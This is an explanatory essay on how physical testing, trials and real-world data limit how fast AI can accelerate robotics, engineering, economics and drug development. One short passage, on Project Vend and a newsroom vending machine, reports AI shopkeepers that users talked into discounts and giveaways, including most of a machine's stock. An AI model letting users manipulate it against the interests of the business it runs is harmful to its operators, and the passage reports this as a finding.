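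This describes the size of the gap well, but it is a poor forecast, because companies are collecting data faster. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of data, or over 11 years' worth, in a single year. If the company doubled its output every year, it would have 100,000 years of data after about 13 years. It is also uncertain whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot.

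Simulation already replaces much of the real practice for robots that fly or walk. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone mostly in simulation, after correcting the simulator with data from about 50 seconds of real flight. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

Handling objects is harder to simulate. Goldberg explains that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and that friction depends on tiny details of the surfaces. One remedy is to vary the simulated friction, weights and sizes so widely that the real values probably fall within the range. OpenAI did this in 2019 to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% with the hardest ones. Newer systems may do much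 better, but even this much practice can leave a large gap between simulated and real performance when the simulator handles contact badly.

Videos of people are plentiful too, with about 35,000 years of them on YouTube. Software can roughly track a hand in a video, but Goldberg does not expect it to recover exact finger movements in the foreseeable future. Video also doesn't record how hard someone is gripping.

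Goldberg would rather put robots to work on narrow tasks now, using conventional engineering where learning isn't reliable enough, and let them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. This is probably the most practical of the options, though Goldberg has an interest in it, and sorting parcels doesn't teach robots much about other tasks, such as handling towels. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are more optimistic, according to The Robot Report, and expect humanoid robots to learn jobs such as factory work and surgery within a few years.

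### Chips, batteries and nuclear fuel

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. An advanced chip can need about 80 patterned layers at slightly more than a day each, which is why one run takes about three months. At first, many of the chips don't work. A simple formula for the *yield*, the share that do, is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of chips measuring one square centimetre work, but only 2% of chips measuring eight. Reducing the defects to 0.1 raises these yields to 90% and 45%.

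To reduce defects, engineers examine the failed chips, change a step and make more wafers. If every attempt took three months, this would take years, so they also make test wafers that go through only a few of the steps and are ready in days or weeks. Tests on these wafers can miss a fault that involves both an early layer and a late one. Design errors can also require a new run. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects had a design that worked properly the first time, even though engineers simulate chips extensively before making them.

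Batteries age even when nobody uses them, so the 40-day charging tests described earlier can't show how a car battery will hold up over ten years. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that age it, often by a factor of about

exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures above absolute zero, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy barrier to the reaction. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, a battery ages 3.4 times as fast at 45 °C as at 25 °C, so ten years of ageing take about three. At 60 °C they take about 16 months, but new reactions may start that would never matter in a car. A hot test can also miss damage that is worse in the cold. If someone charges a cold battery quickly, metallic lithium can build up inside it, and warming the battery reduces this.

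Nuclear fuel usually spends four to six years in a power reactor. Researchers can test new fuel faster in a reactor that produces more neutrons, but the extra fission also makes the fuel hotter. The difference in temperature between the centre and the surface of a cylindrical pellet is

ΔT = qr²/4k

where q is the heat produced per unit of volume, r is the pellet's radius and k here is its thermal conductivity. Halving the radius therefore lets the fuel run at four times the power with the same temperature difference. Five years of fission could then take 15 months. Slow corrosion of the metal tube around the fuel would still need its own test.

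Testing many pieces of fuel at once helps show that failures are rare. Between 2006 and 2009, Idaho National Laboratory irradiated about 300,000 tiny coated fuel particles and found no failures during the irradiation. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 would fail under those conditions. Testing ten times as many particles without a failure would have made that limit ten times lower, but the irradiation would still have taken about three years.

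### Wright's law

Engineers also learn by manufacturing a product after they know it works. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. *Wright's law* is the general form of this pattern:

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

The cost of the x-th unit is C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b), where b is about 0.32 if each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by 20%. If the first unit costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the thousandth about $108,000. The price of solar panels has followed a similar curve since the 1970s.

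People usually explain the law by saying that workers and engineers find problems and shortcuts as they make more units. But lower prices also increase sales, so the correlation doesn't prove that making more units lowers costs. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) avoided this problem by studying American production in the Second World War, when the military's needs determined how much factories made. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. This suggests that better research could lower costs without more production, but that much of the learning requires making things. AI might help an aircraft manufacturer learn more from each plane, but it would have less effect on how soon the company could build its next 1,000.

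### Starship and airliners

SpaceX develops its Starship rocket by launching prototypes, knowing they may fail. It flew 11 between April 2023 and October 2025, about one every three months. On the first flight several engines failed, and the exhaust tore up the concrete under the launch pad. Seven months later SpaceX launched from a water-cooled steel plate, and all 33 booster engines worked. In January 2025 another Starship caught fire and broke up. SpaceX said the probable cause was a vibration several times stronger than any it had seen in ground tests, so only a flight could have exposed the problem. Frequent launches shorten each round of testing, but they are expensive and can endanger others. Debris from the January flight fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course.

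Aircraft manufacturers have to show that an airliner is safe before selling it. Airbus flew five A350s for about 2,600 hours in the 15 months between the model's first flight and its certification in 2014. Regulators require that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through test flights alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 750 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year.

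Manufacturers therefore test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about independence and the crew are correct. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Two crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died in the crashes in 2018 and 2019.

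AI could speed up much of the design and analysis, but Duraisamy is probably right that airliners will still need prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests. Starship will also need a long flight record before it can carry passengers routinely. It would take about 300 successful flights in a row to show with 95% confidence, from flights alone, that fewer than one in 100 fails. That would take 75 years at one flight every three months, or ten months at one a day.

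## Economics: how people and markets respond

People can change what they do after reading a prediction or hearing about a new policy, whereas a rocket's flight doesn't depend on what anyone has predicted about it. Economists also need facts that nobody has written down, such as how much a particular grocer would pay for a crate of tomatoes this afternoon. So even someone with excellent theories and decades of data may not know what will happen when a company changes a price or a government changes a tax.

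### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a small part of the knowledge the planner would need. Statistics don't solve this, since they lump together things that differ in important ways. A report might show ten tonnes of tomatoes in a warehouse, but only the manager knows that two tonnes will rot by Friday, so she cuts the price.

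Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, whether the cause was a closed mine or a new use for tin.

Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. A canning company may not know how cheaply it could switch to aluminium until tin gets expensive and its engineers look into it. Asking people in advance is not a reliable substitute. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35.

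The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought computers had made Hayek's argument out of date. He wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve the equations of supply and demand in less than a second. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue more cautiously in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can turn know-how once kept in people's heads into data and process far more of it in one place, which could favour larger firms and more central decisions.

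Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2020 that faster computing doesn't solve the main problem with central planning. People often have reasons to hide what they want or what they can do, and a planner who stops them from trading also loses the data that trading produces. Ride-hailing companies show how both sides can be partly right. A central computer sets fares better than any taxi driver could, but it does so using data on how many people accept each fare. AI may replace much of the work that traders and managers do with market information, but it still needs data on people's real choices.

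### When a policy changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models described how people had behaved under past policies, and Lucas argued that people would behave differently under new ones. His argument is now called the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose that unemployment in some country follows the rule

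unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. For decades, inflation has varied between 0 and 4%, and people have always expected 2%. Unemployment has therefore been 6% in years without inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. An economist who extends this line would predict that 8% inflation will bring unemployment down to 2%. If the government tries it, the prediction will be right at first. Once workers and companies expect 8% inflation, they will set wages to match, and unemployment will return to 5%. More records from the same decades wouldn't have revealed this, because expected inflation never changed in them. It is the same gap between observing and intervening that the causal hierarchy theorem describes.

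Lucas accepted that the old models could make good short-term forecasts while policy stayed the same. For new policies, he wanted economists to model the goals and beliefs behind people's choices, which may change less than the choices themselves. This approach can work without a live test. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden estimated how commuters around San Francisco weighed time against money when choosing between cars and buses. Before the BART rail system opened, he predicted that 6.3% of them would use it. The official forecast was 15%, and the true figure was 6.2%.

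McFadden admitted that some of this accuracy was luck. A train is also much like a bus with a different speed and fare, so his commuters had already made similar choices. Predicting how people will respond to something less familiar is harder, and economists have to simplify models of whole economies drastically before they can get any numbers from them. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that the models Lucas's followers built to avoid his critique are also subject to it, and that people should be sceptical of predictions from any such model.

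### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose drivers can enter a city by a bridge or a tunnel, and 70% would normally take the bridge. An app now publishes a forecast of the share who will take it, p. Some drivers avoid the bridge if the forecast is high, so the true share becomes

0.8 − 0.6p

If the app forecasts 70%, only 38% take the bridge. The forecast would have been correct if nobody had seen it.

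Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani pointed out in 1954 that if people respond smoothly to forecasts, there is usually still one that remains correct after publication. Here it is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. But the forecaster has to know the formula to find it, and can learn how drivers respond to forecasts only by publishing some. If an app published the previous day's share as its forecast every morning, the true share would be 38%, 57%, 46% and 53% on successive days, and would slowly approach 50%. If each percentage point in the forecast moved the true share by more than one point, the swings would grow instead.

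### How often good ideas survive a test

Companies that run websites can measure people's responses faster than almost anyone else in economics. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows some users the current page and others a new version, then compares what they do. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that fewer than a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that the share was lower still at Bing, the company's search engine. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on these tests, puts Bing's success rate at about 10 to 20% in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*. These figures are more than a decade old, and Bing's rate was low partly because earlier tests had already found the easy improvements. Still, people who knew the product well had thought these ideas worth building.

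Experts also overlook good ideas. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested a new way to display ad headlines on Bing (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017). Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

Most of these tests last a week or two, and each version reaches between 100,000 and several million users, according to Kohavi's *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*. The tests need this many users because most improvements are small. If 5% of visitors buy something and a company wants to detect a rise to 5.05%, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 3 million people in each group. Bing can reach that many people in days, but a shop with 10,000 visitors a week would need more than eleven years.

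A test this short can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. When a bug made Bing's search results worse during a test, searches per user rose by 10% and revenue by 30%. People searched again because they had not found what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements. Over a year, many of them would probably have switched to another search engine.

Kohavi says that by about 2014 the number of tests at Bing depended on how quickly engineers could write the code for new ideas, and no longer on the testing system, which could put each user in 15 experiments at once. AI agents are very good at writing this code, so companies with many users should be able to test many more ideas.

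### More code, but few more users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happened when more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, started using AI. They matched each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together saved 180% more batches of code changes and worked on 50% more projects. They released only 30% more software, though this figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot release software by themselves.

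Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If one stage produces A times as much as before, and people put in the same effort at the next stage, that next stage produces

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The 0.75 and the power of −3 come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. Even with an infinite amount of code, the next stage would produce only 1.59 times as much. After five stages, releases would rise by about 9%, which is close to the 10% they observed for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing changes for review. The researchers call the model highly stylised, but it does show why writing code even faster would add little.

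The increase in app releases hasn't led to more use. Between 2023 and early 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store each month. By April 2026 the number was about 100,000. But in each of the three stores with usage data, total use of new apps in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

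Many of the new apps may have failed in the market because they aren't worth using, or adoption may be delayed because people haven't found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they have barely a year of data since the newer agents appeared. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says the results reflect ways of working that companies designed before AI. Better organisation could therefore raise the number of releases, but it would not give people more time to try new apps.

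### Luck among a million strategies

Having more ideas can make test results less reliable if a smaller share of them work. Suppose a company tests 500 ideas, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting an idea that works and a 5% chance of passing one that doesn't. If a third of the ideas work, about 133 good ones and 17 bad ones will pass, so 89% of the successes are real. If only one of the 500 works, about 25 bad ideas will pass, and a success has only a 3.1% chance of being real. Kohavi gives the same two percentages. An AI that produces hundreds of weak ideas could fill a company's results with false successes.

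A website can deal with this by retesting the successes on new users. An idea that started with the 3.1% chance would be back at 89% after passing two more tests. An investor studying the last five years of share prices can't do the same, because those five years happened only once.

Investors often judge a trading strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. The American stock market's long-run ratio is somewhere around 0.4. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but over y years its measured ratio will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The chance that a normally distributed result lands more than z standard deviations above its average is very roughly e^(−z²/2). Among N strategies, the best one should therefore reach about the z for which this chance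 is 1/N, and so

best Sharpe ratio by luck ≈ √(2 ln N / y)

| Worthless strategies tested on five years of data | Best Sharpe ratio from the formula | More exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.23 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.35 | 2.2 |

A fund manager with a true ratio of 1 would be doing very well, but someone who tries 45 useless ideas can expect to find one that looks just as good. An AI system that tried a million such ideas could expect to find one that looks twice as good. The formula assumes that the strategies are unrelated, but many are slight variations on each other, so the real effect of luck is smaller. That effect also grows slowly with N, so a strategy with a measured ratio of 5 would deserve attention even after a million attempts.

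The safest way to test a trading strategy is to wait for new prices. An investor needs about eight years of them to have an 80% chance of showing that a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is better than nothing. A strategy with a ratio of 5 would need about four months, but such strategies are rare, and other traders soon copy them.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 patterns in share prices that academics had reported. Between the end of each study's data and its publication, returns from the pattern were 26% lower than in the study. After publication, they were 58% lower. McLean and Pontiff reason that luck in the original data can explain at most the initial 26% drop. They attribute the further fall to investors who read the research and traded on it, which moved prices and reduced the remaining profit.

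### Simulated people

When testing real people is slow and expensive, researchers could ask a language model to answer as those people would. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, only some participants read a message, and then everyone answers the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different imaginary Americans, with and without the message, and used the difference between the two sets of answers as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

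The version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not simply recalling results it had read. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of experts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. The model's predictions are accurate enough to help choose which of 20 messages to test, but not to decide whether the best one is worth paying for.

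Predicting what a particular person will do is harder. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to create a *digital twin* of each person. The twins matched people's answers to a large American social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it. If someone repeats 80% of their earlier answers, a twin that matches 68% of them scores 85%.

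In a broader test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
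| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, so even random answers score well. The hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality tests, where models often had a low average error because they stayed close to what most people answer.

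The results differ from Park's partly because the two studies calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everybody likes clean water more than tax audits, so a twin can do well on that measure without capturing much about the individual. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which is what a company needs to predict who will buy its product.

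The twins' average answers were also inaccurate, typically missing the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would be about as accurate. The twins were also too knowledgeable and too rational. In tests of the tendency to stay with a default option, they showed a strong effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the well-known result from their training data. Switching to other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

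Some researchers run whole studies on simulated people. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton had a language model propose causes and effects in situations such as an auction, then test them on simulated participants. The auction results closely matched economic theory. Such simulations are useful for working out what a theory implies, but given how rational the twins were, the match is weak evidence about real bidders.

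Training on more real answers seems to help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and its predictions for new studies matched the real answers 36% better. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated people as unreliable replacements for real ones and suggests using both kinds of answers together. A statistician can subtract the variation between people that the model predicted, which reduces the number of participants needed by up to the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers. The reduction would be up to 4% at the twins' average correlation of 0.20, and up to 31% for their answers about feeling a lack of control, where the correlation was 0.555.

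### Few recessions and slow trials

Governments can rarely run anything like an A/B test. The United States had 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020, and economists who want to predict the next one have little else to learn from. An indicator that gives warnings at random, with a 50% chance of one before each recession, would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of warning of all 12. If an AI system tried a million such indicators, about 244 would have warned of all 12. Requiring few false alarms would remove many of these. Data from other countries would also help, but recessions often hit many countries at once, so those data are not fully independent.

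Randomised trials of policies can take decades to produce their most important results. Between 1994 and 1998 the US government offered housing vouchers by lottery to some of about 4,600 poor families, so that they could move to better neighbourhoods. Early studies found little effect on the parents' earnings. In 2016 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who moved before they were 13 earned 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had not received a voucher. The researchers did not need a large survey because they used existing tax records, but nobody could have measured the children's adult earnings until they grew up.

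Sometimes events produce a comparison without a trial, which economists call a *natural experiment*. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase, and found no fall in employment in New Jersey. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records and found that employment had fallen. Finding many more natural experiments in old laws and records may be the most useful contribution AI could make here, though it can't find one for a policy that no government has tried.

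### AI shopkeepers and forecasters

Researchers can also test AI agents by letting them run a business. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, created a simulated vending machine business with $500 in starting money. In results from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, while a person who tried it once ended with $844. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money.

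Claude found suppliers for unusual products, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15. The simulation had no staff who talked the shopkeeper into bad deals for fun. With newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop mostly made a profit by late 2025. But that December, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation. The failures showed what to fix, and each new group of customers found different weaknesses.

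AI does better at forecasting. Researchers often measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model in its ForecastBench test and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

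An AI system can forecast thousands of events at once, but researchers have to wait for the events before they can score the forecasts. Testing the system on past events is quicker, though its training data may include the outcomes. A good forecasting record also doesn't show that a model can choose good policies. It might predict next year's unemployment both with and without an interest-rate rise, but the central bank will either raise the rate or not, so researchers can check only one of the two predictions.

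## Medicine: predicting whether a drug will work in people

Medical researchers can test a new drug by giving it to half the patients in a trial and comparing them with the other half. Most new drugs fail in such a trial or never reach one. Only about 8% of the drugs that companies start testing in people reach the market.

### From target to approval

Drug developers usually begin with a *target*, typically a protein that they think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. If the results are good enough, the company starts trials in people. A Phase I trial tests which doses are safe in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. A Phase II trial tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. A Phase III trial compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to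 3,000 patients. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve the drug.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated how many drugs got through each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Share that moved on | Share of the original drugs left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 52% |
| Phase II | 29% | 15% |
| Phase III | 58% | 8.7% |
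| Regulator's review | 91% | 7.9% |

Other estimates differ, especially for Phase III. The FDA's rough figures, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* repeats, are success rates of 70% in Phase I, 33% in Phase II and 25 to 30% in Phase III, or about 6% overall. In both sets of figures, at least two-thirds of the drugs that enter Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, fail there.

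Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a *Wall Street Journal* column reprinted in Hindustan Times, explains that most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks well, but the locks have too little to do with the disease.

Phase II also has the most room for improvement. Raising its success rate by ten percentage points, from 29% to 39%, would produce about 35% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates. A ten-point increase in Phase III would produce only 17% more. David Shaywitz co-wrote a 2026 review of AI in drug development for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. He says in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that the benefit was also greatest around Phase II in the review's model. But most AI work is on the earlier search for molecules,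 where data are plentiful.

A drug's chance of success is separate from the time it takes to prove that it works, though people often confuse the two. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a board member at Anthropic, forecasts them separately. He says that within a decade AI could cut the average development time from 12 years to eight, and he hopes that it could raise the share of drugs that win approval from 8% to 12%. The higher approval rate would reduce the number of drugs a company has to try for each approval from about 12 to eight, even if every trial took as long as before.

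### What a better proxy is worth

Companies can't try thousands of molecules on patients, so they choose among them with proxies, such as the effect on cells or mice. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Each candidate has a score Y on the proxy and a true benefit in people, R. The company selects candidates whose score is at least y, and a candidate works if its benefit is at least r. The chance that a selected candidate works is therefore

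P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

In the model, both quantities follow a bell curve. The correlation between them, ρ, is the proxy's *predictive validity*. If ρ is 1, the proxy ranks all the candidates correctly, and if it is 0, the ranking is no better than chance.

Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in people, so a company that picks at random has a 1% chance of success. The table shows the model's results if the company instead picks only the candidates that score highest on a proxy.

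| Correlation with benefit in people | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

A company with a correlation of 0.4 that tests 1,000 candidates for each one it selects has a 14% chance. Testing ten times as many candidates raises this to 21%, while raising the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 23%. With a correlation of 0.1, testing more candidates hardly helps.

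This is because very high scores are rare. The best candidate in 1,000 scores about 3.4 standard deviations above average on the proxy, and the best in 10,000 scores about 4.0. A candidate's expected benefit is its score multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the expected benefit from 1.3 standard deviations to 1.6. Increasing the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 1.7 without any extra tests.

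However, when the proxy is already very good and effective drugs are extremely rare, testing more candidates can help more than a small improvement in the proxy. Scannell and Bosley claim only that a 0.1 improvement in the proxy helps more over much of the range that matters in drug discovery.

Adding more tests of the same quality helps less than using one better test. In one of their examples, a tenth of the candidates would work, and each test passes a tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the benefit in people finds one effective drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 need 70 candidates to find one, and more of the drugs they select don't work. An extra test can even make the choice worse if it mostly agrees with the first test but is only weakly related to the benefit in people.

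### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Research spending per approved drug therefore rose nearly a hundredfold. Scannell and three colleagues named this trend *Eroom's law* in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

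The tools improved over the same period. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make about 800 times as many molecules per year. Reading DNA became more than a billion times faster. But drugs entering trials became more likely to fail than they were in the 1970s.

The table shows how this could happen. A company that tests 1,000 candidates per selection using a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 has a 23% chance of success. If it later tests 10,000 per selection with a slightly worse proxy (0.4), its chance falls to 21%.

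Scannell and Bosley suggest that proxies got worse on average because researchers had less use for the good ones once those had led to effective drugs. For example, a drug that cures a bacterial infection in mice has a good chance of curing it in people. Researchers found many antibiotics with such tests, and then had less need to look for more. Alzheimer's disease has no comparable test. Mice don't naturally get the disease, and many drugs that helped genetically altered mice have failed in patients. Researchers keep using these mice because they have nothing much better.

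This hypothesis is plausible but very hard to test. To measure a proxy's correlation with benefit, someone would have to try many drugs on both the proxy and people, including drugs that did badly on the proxy. Scannell and Bosley admit that most estimates of this correlation will be educated guesses. They also point out that approvals increased from about 2012, and they credit the increase to better models of particular cancers and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

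Eroom's law has other explanations. One is that new drugs have to compete with all the good old ones, which are often cheap. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an investor in young biotechnology companies, attributes the trend mainly to the rising cost of clinical trials. If that is right, a better proxy would still save money by preventing failures, but cheaper trials would help even if predictions didn't improve.

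### What models learn from cells and animals

An AI model trained on the results of a laboratory test can't easily predict what happens in people better than the test itself does. Suppose a test on cells has a correlation of 0.4 with benefit in patients, and a model predicts the test's results with a correlation of 0.9. If the model's errors are unrelated to the benefit, the model's correlation with benefit is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. Even with a perfect virtual cell, researchers would still need to find out how well a cell represents a patient.

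Such a model can be valuable because it is cheap to run. In Scannell and Bosley's model, using predictions with a correlation of 0.36 to pick the best of a million molecules gives a 28% chance of success, twice the chance from testing 1,000 in the laboratory with a correlation of 0.4. But a laboratory test with a correlation of 0.6 would give a 35% chance with only 1,000 molecules.

Models can get around the limit. If a test gives noisy results, a model trained on many of them can average out the noise and predict benefit better than any single result does. A model can also combine tests that measure different things. But Shaywitz warns that pooling data is risky because the same experiment can give different results in another laboratory.

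Animals are often poor proxies for people too. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a review which found that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised trials in people. It also reports that, despite massive investment, researchers have found no evidence that animal results for stroke carry over to people. An AI trained on data from those animals could predict very accurately which drugs will work in other animals without being able to predict which will help stroke patients.

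Human genetic data can help researchers choose better drug targets. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein less active, which is a bit like taking a drug that inhibits that protein for life. If they rarely get a disease, the protein is a promising target for treating it. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval as drugs without it. Much of the genetic data already exists, so AI can use it to look for targets now.

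Albergotti expects the next generation of drugs to come from finding patterns in massive datasets, without much understanding of why the drugs work. This is possible under Scannell and Bosley's model, but the source of the data is crucial. Albergotti's example of measuring thousands of proteins in human blood is promising because the data come from people. Taking ten times as many measurements with a misleading cell test would be much less useful.

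### Learning from small human studies

A small early trial can lead to new ideas as well as rule out bad ones. In the 1880s a patient of the physician Arnold Cahn took the wrong white powder for intestinal worms. The Business Times' *AI for life science* recounts that the worms survived but the patient's fever went down. The powder was acetanilide, which led chemists to paracetamol. A century later, Pfizer tested sildenafil as a heart drug, then sold it as Viagra after men in the early trials reported erections.

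Scannell and Bosley argue that drug discovery in its most productive decades often resembled screening drugs in people. Doctors tried few drugs, and many of their studies were badly designed by modern standards, but they observed the patients they wanted to treat. Doctors still discover a surprising number of new uses for the thousand or so approved drugs.

A trial with 20 patients can easily give the wrong answer by chance. Adding patients reduces that risk, while errors caused by differences between mice and people remain however many mice are tested. Small trials can also show why a drug failed. If blood tests or scans show that it never reached its target, chemists can try another molecule. If the drug blocked the target completely and the patients got no better, other companies should probably stop designing drugs for that target.

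These results would be especially useful for training AI, since they connect a molecule's effects in the body with what happens to the patient. But companies can't safely give people thousands of untested molecules, so they will still need cells and animals for the first selection.

### The record of AI-derived drugs

By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker. The Business Times reports that roughly 175 AI-derived programmes have entered human trials, so most of the evidence comes from earlier phases.

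Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count of AI-discovered molecules that succeeded in clinical trials in 2024. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 (88%) had succeeded. Of the ten that had completed Phase II, four had succeeded.

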